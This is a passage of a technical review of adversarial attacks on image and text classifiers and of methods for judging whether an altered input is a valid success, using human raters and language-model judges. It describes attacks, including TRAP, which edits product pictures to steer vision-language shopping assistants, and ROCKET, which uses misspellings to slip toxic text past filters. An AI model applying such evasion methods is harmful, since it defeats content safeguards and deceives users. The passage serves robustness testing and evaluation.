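*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) varies the words rather than the editor's internal numbers. A captioning model first describes the photograph. A language model, LLaMA-7B, then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the type of image, such as a photograph or a painting. Prabhu and colleagues had trained LLaMA-7B on about 600 such edits from GPT-3.5.

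A filter discards edits whose new words are too close in meaning to the correct label, since changing "dog" to "cat" would change the answer. The program then finds a hidden representation from which Stable Diffusion can rebuild the original photograph, and generates the picture again with the new caption. It reuses the original's *attention maps*, which link words to regions of the picture, so that the rest of the scene stays in place. A CLIP check removes pictures whose changes don't match the change in the caption.

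In one example, a photograph shows huskies pulling a sled. The program changes "husky" to "schnauzer", and ResNet-50 no longer classifies the image as "dog sled". A person would still see a dog sled, so the edit suggests that the classifier relies partly on the breed.

The test used photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. The control column gives accuracy on photographs that the program rebuilt without any edit, and the next column gives accuracy after random words in the caption were replaced.

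| Victim model | Original | Rebuilt | Random words | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The control rules out the generator's own artefacts as the cause, and Instruct2Attack's plain snow edit serves a similar purpose. Each model then lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points on LANCE's edits, a small drop next to Instruct2Attack's. Unlike Instruct2Attack, LANCE doesn't use the victim model while editing, so its figures estimate how often a sensible edit causes an error, while Instruct2Attack's show how often an optimiser searching for an error can find one.

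Image quality was reasonable. FID was 55.4, compared with 13.6 for the rebuilt photographs. Fifteen people rated 50 edited pictures at 4.2 out of 5 for realism and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The other 5% could account for a good part of the drop in accuracy, because a classifier with 80% accuracy could lose about four points just because the label no longer fits those pictures. In one such failure, the program changed a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar".

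The accuracy test needs only labels, but Prabhu and colleagues also rank the kinds of edit, which requires class probabilities. They rank each kind by how much it shifts the victim's probability for the correct class, and background changes came first.

### Changing the hidden vector

Wang and colleagues use no instruction. Their first attack adds noise to a photograph step by step to obtain a hidden vector, then adjusts the vector, the diffusion model's weights, or both, until the regenerated picture fools the victim model. The adjustment minimises the LPIPS distance between the two pictures minus the difference between a classifier's outputs on them. That classifier is the victim model in one version and Inception V3, a surrogate trained on ImageNet, in the other, where the attacker uses the victim model's labels only to decide when to stop.

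Their second attack copies part of the hidden vector for another person's image into the vector for the original image. It uses maps computed from the victim model's gradients to select the features that matter most for the model's decision, then enlarges the copied area until the label changes. The model's scores determine how fast the area grows.

They compared these with LatentHSJA, a 2022 attack by Na, Ji and Kim that does search with labels alone. It applies HopSkipJumpAttack to a GAN's hidden vector, starting from an image that the victim already labels differently.

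The main victim model was a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 people with 89.1% accuracy. Each attack ran on 500 face photographs. The FID between two sets of unaltered photographs was 30.7.

| What the attacker changes | Gradients from | Success | FID | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | Victim | 100.0% | 37.9 | 7.7 |
| Hidden vector | Inception V3 | 59.2% | 115.0 | 43.2 |
| Vector and diffusion model | Victim | 99.4% | 36.7 | 5.0 |
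| Vector and diffusion model | Inception V3 | 100.0% | 94.4 | 11.7 |
| Copied features, Grad-CAM map | Victim | 98.8% to 99.2% | 64.4 to 65.8 | 14.7 to 15.3 |
| LatentHSJA | None | 100.0% | 83.5 | 1,000 |

The surrogate version reaches complete success after about 12 labels, but the high FID suggests that it does so largely by distorting each face until the recogniser gives another name, which almost guarantees success. The surrogate, Inception V3, was trained to recognise objects, not these 307 people, so it can't direct the attack to the features the victim uses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures look unrealistic and unlike the originals.

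LatentHSJA needs far more queries than the surrogate version but produces better pictures by FID, even though it ran with only 1,000 queries, a twentieth of its default budget. On a second task, labelling faces as male or female, LatentHSJA reached 100% with an FID of 28.6, while the surrogate version with both parts adjusted reached 97.4% with an FID of 235.5. FID measures only whether the whole set of pictures looks like real faces, not whether each picture resembles its original. An attack that starts from someone else's photograph could therefore score well and still change who is in the picture.

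The same doubt applies to copied features. If an attacker transplants another person's eyes and nose onto a face and the recogniser gives a different name, that name may be correct. These attacks provide evidence about access and image quality, but identity recognition is a poor task for testing whether an edit keeps the correct label.

### Steering each denoising step

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from text alone, like the prompt searches in the previous section, but they keep the prompt fixed and steer the image while it forms. Their method also makes an ordinary image from the same noise and limits how far the adversarial image can differ from it, so in effect it edits an image it made itself.

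The main difficulty is that a half-denoised picture is a poor input for a classifier. An attacker who computes gradients on it may make changes that later steps undo. Running all the remaining steps before each adjustment would give the classifier a finished picture, but it would take much more computation, and the adjustments may exploit flaws in the generator instead of the classifier.

Hu and colleagues use an intermediate method. At each step, the program jumps ahead in at most four large steps to make a rough sketch of the final picture. A surrogate model classifies the sketch, and the attacker uses the gradient to adjust the current noisy picture. The program then discards the sketch, takes one normal denoising step and repeats the process. It also weakens the prompt's influence near the edges, leaving more freedom to alter the background.

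The experiments tested six generated pictures per label on six classifiers: ResNet-50, ResNet-152, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T, Inception V3 and Swin-B. In the harder task, a mistake counts only if the predicted label falls outside the correct label's broader category, so confusing two kinds of shark doesn't count. An attack also succeeds only if the victim classifier labels the ordinary picture correctly.

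| Surrogate | Success, ImageNet labels | Success, broader labels | LPIPS, broader labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.033 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.7% | 55.4% | 0.039 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 75.8% | 57.4% | 0.036 |
| ResNet-50 with transformed inputs | 75.8% | 57.4% | 0.048 |

These averages include the surrogate, on which success is close to 100%. Without it, the averages in the first row would fall to about 54% and 37%. Still, the distances are small, and an automatic quality score was about 0.81 out of 1 in every row. With the last surrogate, a simple noise attack succeeded more often on the broader labels (63.7%), but its distance was 0.207.

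The sketch is the most important part. With ViT-B/16 as surrogate and a slightly looser limit, adding a sketch of four large steps raised success on the broader labels from 43.3% to 60.1% and the time per image from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

Transfer to vision-language models was weaker. With a small CLIP model as surrogate, the attack fooled LLaVA-1.5 on 22.2% of pictures and Qwen2.5-VL on 35.1%, up from 11.1% and 16.2% without the sketch. The models chose among four vehicles, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 pictures. Hu and colleagues also made three-dimensional objects that ResNet-50 misread 92.2% of the time by the same measure. ResNet-50 was both surrogate and victim in that experiment, and it recognised only 21.5% of the ordinary objects.

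### TRAP: changing which picture a system selects

Some vision-language systems choose between pictures, as when a shopping assistant picks one product from a page of results. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) attacks that choice. The attacker can edit one picture, such as the photograph in their own listing, and can see but not alter the competing pictures. They have no access to the system's parameters.

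The attack starts with CLIP's vector for the picture and a flattering description such as "luxury" or "premium quality". Gradient descent moves the picture's vector towards the description's, while two other loss terms keep the result close to the original in LPIPS distance and preserve details unrelated to the description, such as shape and colour. Stable Diffusion turns each vector into a picture. The method also computes a map of where to edit, but the published formula averages the map to a single number, which can't direct the edit to any region.

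After a round of adjustments, the attacker shows the victim the new picture among its competitors several times, counts how often the victim selects it, and keeps the best version so far. All the gradients come from CLIP and other networks that the attacker runs, and the victim returns only its choices. TRAP is therefore a surrogate attack that uses label-like feedback to score pictures and decide when to stop. It relies on the victim and CLIP responding to similar features.

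Kang and colleagues report 100% success on LLaVA-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.1, using pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The algorithm stops once the system selects the edited picture at least 1/n of the time, where n is the number of pictures. This is the rate expected from random choice, or 25% with four pictures. If the reported success uses the same threshold, it means only that the system selected every edited picture at least as often as chance would.

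There is also no correct label to preserve here. A system that ranks the more luxurious-looking product higher may be assessing the picture accurately. The picture is deceptive because it differs from the product, which the system has no access to.

### Which attacks need only labels

"Language-guided" describes how someone specifies an attack, regardless of what access the attack needs or whether the edit is semantic. In *DarkLLM* (2026), a written instruction sets the attacker's goal, such as making an image-segmentation model find no objects. The attacker uses surrogate models to make a perturbation, adds it to the image, and transfers the attack to the victim model.

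| Attack | Information from the victim during the attack | Source of gradients | Searches with labels alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour shifts | Labels | None | Yes |
| LatentHSJA | Labels | None | Yes |
| LANCE, accuracy test | None until the final test | None | No search |
| LANCE, ranking of edits | None until the final test, then probabilities | None | No search |
| Instruct2Attack | Gradients and labels | Victim | No |
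| Instruct2Attack, transferred | None until the final test | Surrogate | No |
| Wang and colleagues, victim version | Gradients and labels | Victim | No |
| Wang and colleagues, surrogate version | Labels, for stopping | Inception V3 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, copied features | Gradients, scores and labels | Victim | No |
| Hu and colleagues | None until the final test | Surrogate | No |
| TRAP | Choices, for scoring and stopping | CLIP and other networks | No |
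| *DarkLLM* | None until the final test | Surrogates | No |

Neither attack with a "yes" uses language. A hard-label attacker could still make the summer road snowy by using the editor to generate candidate images. Suppose the attacker makes 20 snow edits of the school bus from different random starts at the usual instruction strength of 7.5, and ResNet-18 labels all of them correctly. The attacker raises the strength to 12 and finds one edit that ResNet-18 classifies as a snowplow. Keeping that random start, the attacker repeatedly halves the interval between the two strengths. The label is "snowplow" at 9.75, "school bus" at 8.6 and "snowplow" at 9.2. These three queries remove more than half of the extra strength. The text attacks also start with a large change and then reduce it.

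The first stage takes the most queries. On ResNet-18 the plain snow edit lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 64.0%, a net loss of about 8% of the correct answers, and on Swin-L it caused no net loss. Repeating the edit from new random starts would help less than the ResNet-18 figure suggests, because a bus that is easy to recognise remains easy in most versions of the snow. Twenty tries would succeed 81% of the time only if each had an independent 8% chance of success. Liu and colleagues don't test repeated starts, so their results can't show how many queries this search would take.

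## Judging whether an altered text is a valid success

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 film reviews. The victim model classifies 900 of them correctly, and the attack flips the label on 450 of those. The attack success rate is 450/900, or 50%. The model still classifies the other 450 correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 450/1,000, or 45%. People then read the 450 altered reviews and find that 60% keep the original meaning, so the original label is still right. Only those 270 are *valid successes*, a rate of 270/900, or 30%.

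The reported success rate depends on which reviews are counted, even before anyone judges the altered texts. Dividing the 450 flips by all 1,000 reviews gives 45%. Adding the 100 reviews that the model misclassified from the start to those flips gives 55%.

A larger query budget also raises the success rate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared two score-based searches on MR under the same rules for acceptable texts. TextFooler's single pass through the words succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews with an average of 77 queries, while the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 95.0% with an average of 3,226. With a budget of 100 queries, TextFooler would probably have succeeded more often than the genetic algorithm.

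A success rate can understate how often the model fails if the similarity threshold is strict, just as it can overstate this if the threshold is loose. Suppose a stricter threshold removes 170 of the 180 invalid flips in the example, but also 80 of the 270 valid ones. The success rate falls from 50% to 22%, while valid success falls only from 30% to 21%. Nearly every remaining flip is a real error, but the attack now misses some errors that it found before.

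### What the automatic scores miss

Changing "good" to "bad" in "Everyone in my family thought this was a good film" reverses the opinion, but the altered sentence would probably still pass all three of the usual automatic checks.

The simplest sentence encoders average the vectors of the words. Suppose an attack replaces "good" with "bad" in a ten-word sentence. If all the word vectors have equal length, "good" and "bad" have a cosine of 0.6, and every other pair of different words has a cosine of 0, then the cosine between the two sentences is (9 + 0.6)/10, or 0.96, because nine of the ten words are the same. Replacing "good" with a true synonym that also has a cosine of 0.6 with it would give the same 0.96.

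Real encoders are more elaborate but have much the same weakness. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed, using one kind of replacement at a time. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Even with random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their minimum at around 0.85 or lower.

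Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity between counter-fitted word vectors distinguishes synonyms in the right sense from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, such as "bad" for "good". It scored only 0.63 against synonyms of the word in another sense, and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". Raising the word-similarity threshold therefore favours wrong word forms over real synonyms.

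For a text of n words, perplexity is (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(−1/n), where pᵢ is the probability the language model assigns to word i given the words before it. Changing "good film" to "bad film" reverses the meaning but hardly changes perplexity, because the two phrases are about equally likely. An unlikely word also raises perplexity less in a longer text. If one replacement is 100 times less likely than the original word and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 58% in a text of ten words and by 2.3% in a text of 200.

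A grammar checker won't flag "a bad film", which is grammatical, and it also misses many real errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker, had found no mistakes. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item into ungrammatical forms, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

### When the attack has maximised the score

These scores are even weaker evidence when the attack used them to choose its text. HQA-Attack looks for the text with the highest encoder similarity, so a high similarity in its results shows that the search worked but isn't independent evidence that the meaning survived. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues can't use any of the four measures in LBA's quality score as an independent check.

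Choosing the candidate with the highest similarity score can raise an attack's score without preserving the meaning any better. Suppose an attacker has 50 candidate texts that preserve the meaning equally well, and the encoder's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 0.02. The top-scoring candidate will on average score about 0.045 above the true value, which is comparable to some of the differences between published attacks.

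Checking the result with a second encoder helps only if its errors differ from the first encoder's, and Chiang and Lee found that several encoders behave similarly. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the checks themselves. Chiang and Lee describe a test of this kind, which replaces words with antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score for the sentence as high as possible.

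### Tightening the limits until people agree

Morris and colleagues had people judge whether TextFooler and the genetic attack preserve a text's meaning. They drew 100 successful altered texts at random for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per text on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

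TextFooler's texts received an average rating of 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one example, TextFooler changed a film's "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people found its texts similar to the originals and classified them correctly. These findings may differ partly because of how the question was worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

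They then looked for limits that people would accept. They raised the minimum cosine between a word and its replacement from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, and used LanguageTool to reject texts with new grammatical errors. They also generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 texts from each, and chose 0.98. That threshold is specific to the BERT sentence encoder they used, so it can't be applied to attacks that use another encoder. The table shows the results of attacks on BERT.

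| Dataset | Meaning before | Meaning after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing only that threshold raised success on MR to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for removing only the sentence threshold and 11.6% for removing only the grammar check. A better search barely helped, since the genetic algorithm reached only 12.0% on MR under the same strict limits. Morris and colleagues attribute TextFooler's earlier apparent advantage over the genetic attack to its looser limits.

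The 10.6% figure does not measure the rate of valid success on MR. The strict limits presumably exclude many texts that people would accept, as in the invented example. They also let some bad texts through. Chiang and Lee found that many replacements in the adjusted attack's texts were ungrammatical verb forms that LanguageTool had missed. The average ratings don't give the share of valid texts either, because an average of 3.3 could come from uniformly doubtful texts or from a mixture of good and terrible ones.

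The raters also disagreed a good deal. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most popular of the five answers for a text. Ten people answering at random would average about 3.8.

### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the replacement words. PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes its replacements from WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. WordNet's synonym for "recommend" as used in "I highly recommend it" is "commend". It lists "urge" and "advocate" under another sense, but PWWS doesn't distinguish between the senses.

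In 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT, only about 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms that matched the original word's meaning in context. Another 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

Hard-label attacks usually take substitute words from the counter-fitted embedding space, but few of these words are synonyms in the right sense. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest words in that space. On average, 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the word. The remaining words, about 27, fitted none of these categories. Some attacks use candidates from BERT instead, which included even fewer synonyms and occasionally an antonym.

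These counts probably exaggerate the problem. WordNet's lists are short, so a good replacement may not be on them, and the software that identifies a word's sense can make mistakes. Chiang and Lee argue that being on the list is a minimum requirement, but they didn't ask people about the 27 other words. A bad synonym also doesn't always make the label wrong, since a film review can stay clearly positive after an attack replaces a neutral noun with a silly one.

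### What 378 readers made of nine attacks

The largest of the three studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured the label directly. It ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp, and showed 378 adults more than 3,000 texts of at most 50 words each.

Each person first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never two versions of the same text. For each one, they labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many words had changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals. The table shows the main results, with preservation of meaning rated from 1 to 4.

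| Attack | Correct sentiment | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
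| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack use a language model to find words that fit the gap, and "bad" fits before "film" as well as "good" does. TextFooler and most hard-label attacks use counter-fitted vectors instead, so the hard-label attacks' texts may be closer to TextFooler's 86% than to BAE's 55%. This is only an inference, because none of the nine attacks works from labels alone.

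Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. Readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

The attacks spoiled about 22% of the texts if a spoiled text clearly expresses the opposite opinion and readers make mistakes at their usual rate on both spoiled and unspoiled texts. If spoiled texts are instead so unclear that readers guess, the attacks spoiled about 44%. The questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative" as answers, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

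The results on naturalness agree closely with earlier ones. In Morris and colleagues' test on MR, people suspected 57.0% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the originals. Readers in the later study suspected 86.8% of the least clear altered texts and 25.5% of the clearest.

Changing more words made texts less clear and more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label. A low perturbation rate is therefore poor evidence of validity. The comparison of suspicion across attacks is a little unfair because Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across perturbation rates up to 40% for most attacks, while FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words.

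One of the study's findings looks like the result of a coding error. The study reports that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammatical mistakes, suspecting 44.6% of texts in the "yes" group and 73.0% in the "no" group. But the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that the grammar is good. If the answers were reversed, that would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when readers see its texts alone and the most when they see the originals too.

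A separate question about whether the altered version added errors doesn't have this problem. Readers answered yes for 40.6% of the texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

### Does the change have to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject the assumption behind these studies that changes to a text should be hard to notice. Someone trying to get an insult past a toxicity filter needs the victim to understand it, but it doesn't matter if the victim notices odd spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the model, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries over keeping the changes small and the grammar good.

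Their attack, ROCKET, follows simple rules that need no knowledge of language processing. It inserts a space or a stray character into a word, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters, and adds distracting words such as "peace" before or after the message. They compared it with earlier attacks on BERT models for five security tasks, where each attack saw only the model's predicted labels. The table gives results on a set of hateful and offensive tweets. People scored validity from 0 to 2 for toxic texts. The last column roughly estimates valid success by multiplying the success rate by half that score.

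| Attack | Success | Average queries | Validity | Estimated valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 5% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 10% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 23% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 44% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 72% |

DeepWordBug, which also misspells words, has the highest success rate, but ROCKET ranks first when validity is taken into account. TextFooler's low figure is partly due to the setting, since it normally uses probabilities to rank words. ROCKET, however, succeeded on only 1.1% and 6.5% of texts in the two spam datasets.

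ROCKET's texts also had lower perplexity than those of the other attacks, despite their spelling, so a tester who relied on perplexity would have rated them the most fluent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the perplexity was low because language models were trained on a lot of similar informal writing.

The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Chen and colleagues still require the altered text to keep its harmful meaning, and they accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the use. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally copied document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't care.

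Anyone testing a toxicity filter should therefore allow misspellings and ask people whether the message is still abusive. For a phishing filter, people should also judge whether the message would arouse suspicion. Naturalness matters again when testing how a sentiment model handles ordinary reviews, because the altered texts need to be ones a reviewer might plausibly write. Practice has been slow to change. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests an attack on the datasets that Chen and colleagues collected, but it lists encoder similarity, perplexity and added grammatical errors as its three measures of text quality.

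### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. Guo and colleagues use one to assess LBA's texts. Researchers usually check such a judge with *Cohen's kappa*, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is how often two raters agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. If two raters each accept 90% of texts at random, they agree 82% of the time, so agreement of 88% gives a κ of only 0.33.

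The most relevant evidence comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), in which two people and a language model judged whether adversarial rewrites kept the original meaning. On 150 examples, agreement (κ) was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the models under attack. A check for favouritism found none, but it covered only judgements of whether the attacked model had made things up, not whether the rewrite had kept its meaning.

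Results on other rating tasks are similar. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judged whether chatbot replies broke given rules. Agreement (κ) was 0.71 between the model and people, and 0.76 among the people. κ for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, with 30 replies per pair, so a single pair's κ is an unreliable estimate of how well people agree.

A model judge whose kappa with a person equals the kappa between two people can't necessarily replace a person. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model sorted chatbots' responses to disagreement into four categories. Its κ with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But where both people chose the same category, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time. With the four categories merged into two, it matched them 85.2% of the time. Testers should therefore ask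 a judge of adversarial texts a simple question, and separately check its answers on the texts where people agree.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more demanding statistical check for deciding when a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one human rater at a time and tests whether the model matches the others as well as that person did. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that models tend to agree with each other more than people do. Using them as raters can therefore hide real disagreement on subjective questions, such as whether a text is hateful.

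The judge's mistakes also bias the final figure, but a small set of human ratings can correct for this. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of valid texts and 30% of invalid ones. In the opening example, it would accept 256.5 of the 270 valid flips and 54 of the 180 invalid ones, or 69% of all 450 flips. The reported valid success rate would then be 34.5% instead of 30%. If s is the acceptance rate for valid texts, e is the rate for invalid texts, and q is the share of all flips accepted, the true share of valid flips is (q − e)/(s − e). In this example, that is (0.69 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 60%.

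The acceptance rates have to come from texts made by the attack under test. A judge may detect TextFooler's strange nouns and still accept a fluent rewrite that drops half the review, as Llama 3 did in the tests by Sultana and colleagues. An attack that uses a judge during its search will also favor texts that the judge wrongly accepts, so a different judge should assess the results.

### A procedure for human rating

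The tester first draws successful texts at random from each attack. Choosing equal numbers from each perturbation rate helps show the effect of changing more words, but the tester then needs to reweight the results to describe the attack as a whole. The original of every sampled text goes into the pool as a control, and no rater sees both versions of a text until the last stage.

Raters shouldn't see the dataset's label, the victim model's answer or the name of the attack. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. With the labels hidden, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. When judging attacks, hiding the labels is worth the extra time because raters tend to accept a label they can see.

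The three questions need separate answers:

| Stage | What the rater sees | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One text | Is this review positive or negative? | Positive, negative, can't tell |
| Naturalness | The same text | Did a person write this, or has a computer altered it? | Person, computer |
| Meaning | Both versions | Do the changes preserve the original meaning? | 1 to 5 |

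Raters choose the label first because seeing the original text would reveal the answer. They judge meaning separately because a change in meaning doesn't always match a change in label. A review can lose most of its content and still be positive, and one small edit to an entailment pair can change its correct label. Morris and colleagues also suggest mixing in a few easy texts with known answers and rejecting the work of raters who get them wrong.

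Five raters per version give a clear majority in most cases. A flip counts as valid if most raters of the altered text give it the original label and most raters of the original agree with that label. A "can't tell" rating counts against the attack. If 60 of 100 sampled flips are valid and the attack success rate is 50%, the valid success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 35% that reflects only the sampling of texts. The tester should fix these rules before seeing any ratings, and report naturalness and meaning separately alongside the result.

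The report should also give the raters' accuracy on the controls and their agreement on each question, both as a percentage and as a chance-corrected figure such as κ. With more than two raters, κ can be averaged over all pairs. Low agreement on the unaltered texts means the task is unclear, while low agreement on only the altered texts suggests the attack has made them ambiguous.

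## Judging whether an altered image is a valid success

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a semantic edit is valid. A limit on it would exclude harmless fog but could allow an edit that paints over a distant dog, even when the dog is the labeled object. A tester has to show that the object is still in the picture, that people still give the picture its original label, and that the edit made the described change. If an edit meant to add fog to a picture of a dog adds none, and the classifier gets the picture wrong, the error is real but isn't evidence about how the classifier handles fog.

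Researchers can easily evaluate an attack without checking how people would label the altered images. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare diffusion-based attacks by success rate, transfer, number of queries, perplexity and ability to get past defences, none of which measures whether people would still give the original label.

### Why the label changed

Suppose a tester gives an image generator the prompt "a dog in thick fog", and the classifier labels three of the pictures as something other than a dog. Ten people who haven't seen the prompt then name everything they can see in each picture. The results are invented:

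| Picture | What ten people name | Classifier's label | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog near the camera, with soft outlines | Dog: 10 | Sheep | The classifier failed on a valid picture |
| A pale, woolly animal | Sheep: 9, dog: 1 | Sheep | The generator drew the wrong animal |
| A dog behind a wire fence | Dog: 10, fence: 9 | Chainlink fence | Both labels are plausible |

Only the first picture is a valid success. In the second, the classifier's label is correct, but the picture doesn't match the prompt. The third contains a dog, so it would pass a check that the object is still there, but the classifier's label also fits. If each person could give only one label, most might say "dog", and their answers would not reveal the problem. Two labels can also be plausible when a picture has only one object, such as a blurred animal that half the people call a dog and half a wolf.

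Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turn some of these distinctions into a formal definition for edited photographs. The original photograph x must have exactly one correct label, and the victim model f must get it right. If P_H(y | x) is the share of people who give image x the label y, the edited image x′ must satisfy

arg max P_H(y | x′) = arg max P_H(y | x), and f(x′) ≠ arg max P_H(y | x′).

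An altered image counts as a success if the most common human label stays the same and the classifier gives a different one. The single-label rule stops an attacker from claiming success by moving the classifier from one right answer to another, but it covers only the original photograph. If an edit adds a fence to a photograph of a dog and the classifier answers "fence", the edit would still pass as long as "dog" remained the most common human answer. A tester should therefore apply the rule to the edited picture too.

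Fazlija and colleagues also require that edited images look about as unmodified to people as real ones do. This requirement suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but a picture of a dog with unconvincing fog added can fail it even though "dog" is still the correct label.

### Control conditions

Even when every picture is valid, some of the errors would have happened without the fog. Different controls measure different sources of error:

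| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, such as "a dog" | Errors on generated dogs without fog |
| Random prompts from the same template | Errors on unusual pictures in general |
| Photograph rebuilt by the editor without an edit | Errors caused by the editing process |
| Labels from people who don't know the prompt | Pictures with the wrong object or a second plausible label |

Classifiers can get many generated images wrong even when the prompt asks for nothing unusual. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the class name, and ResNet-50 classified only 68% correctly. Accuracy rose to 74% when the generator's representation of each class was adapted to ImageNet's own photographs. If the same classifier got 40% of snowy pictures wrong, the snow would account for only 8 to 14 percentage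 points of that error, since 26% to 32% of the plain pictures were already misclassified.

People need to label the pictures that the classifier got right as well as the ones it got wrong, because the error rate on valid pictures depends on the total number of valid pictures. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 90 of 200 pictures of dogs in fog, an error rate of 45%. People see a dog and nothing else that fits a label in 60 of those 90 pictures, and in 100 of the other 110. The error rate on valid pictures is then 60/160, or 37.5%. If the same calculation gives 10% for plain prompts, fog adds 27.5 percentage points.

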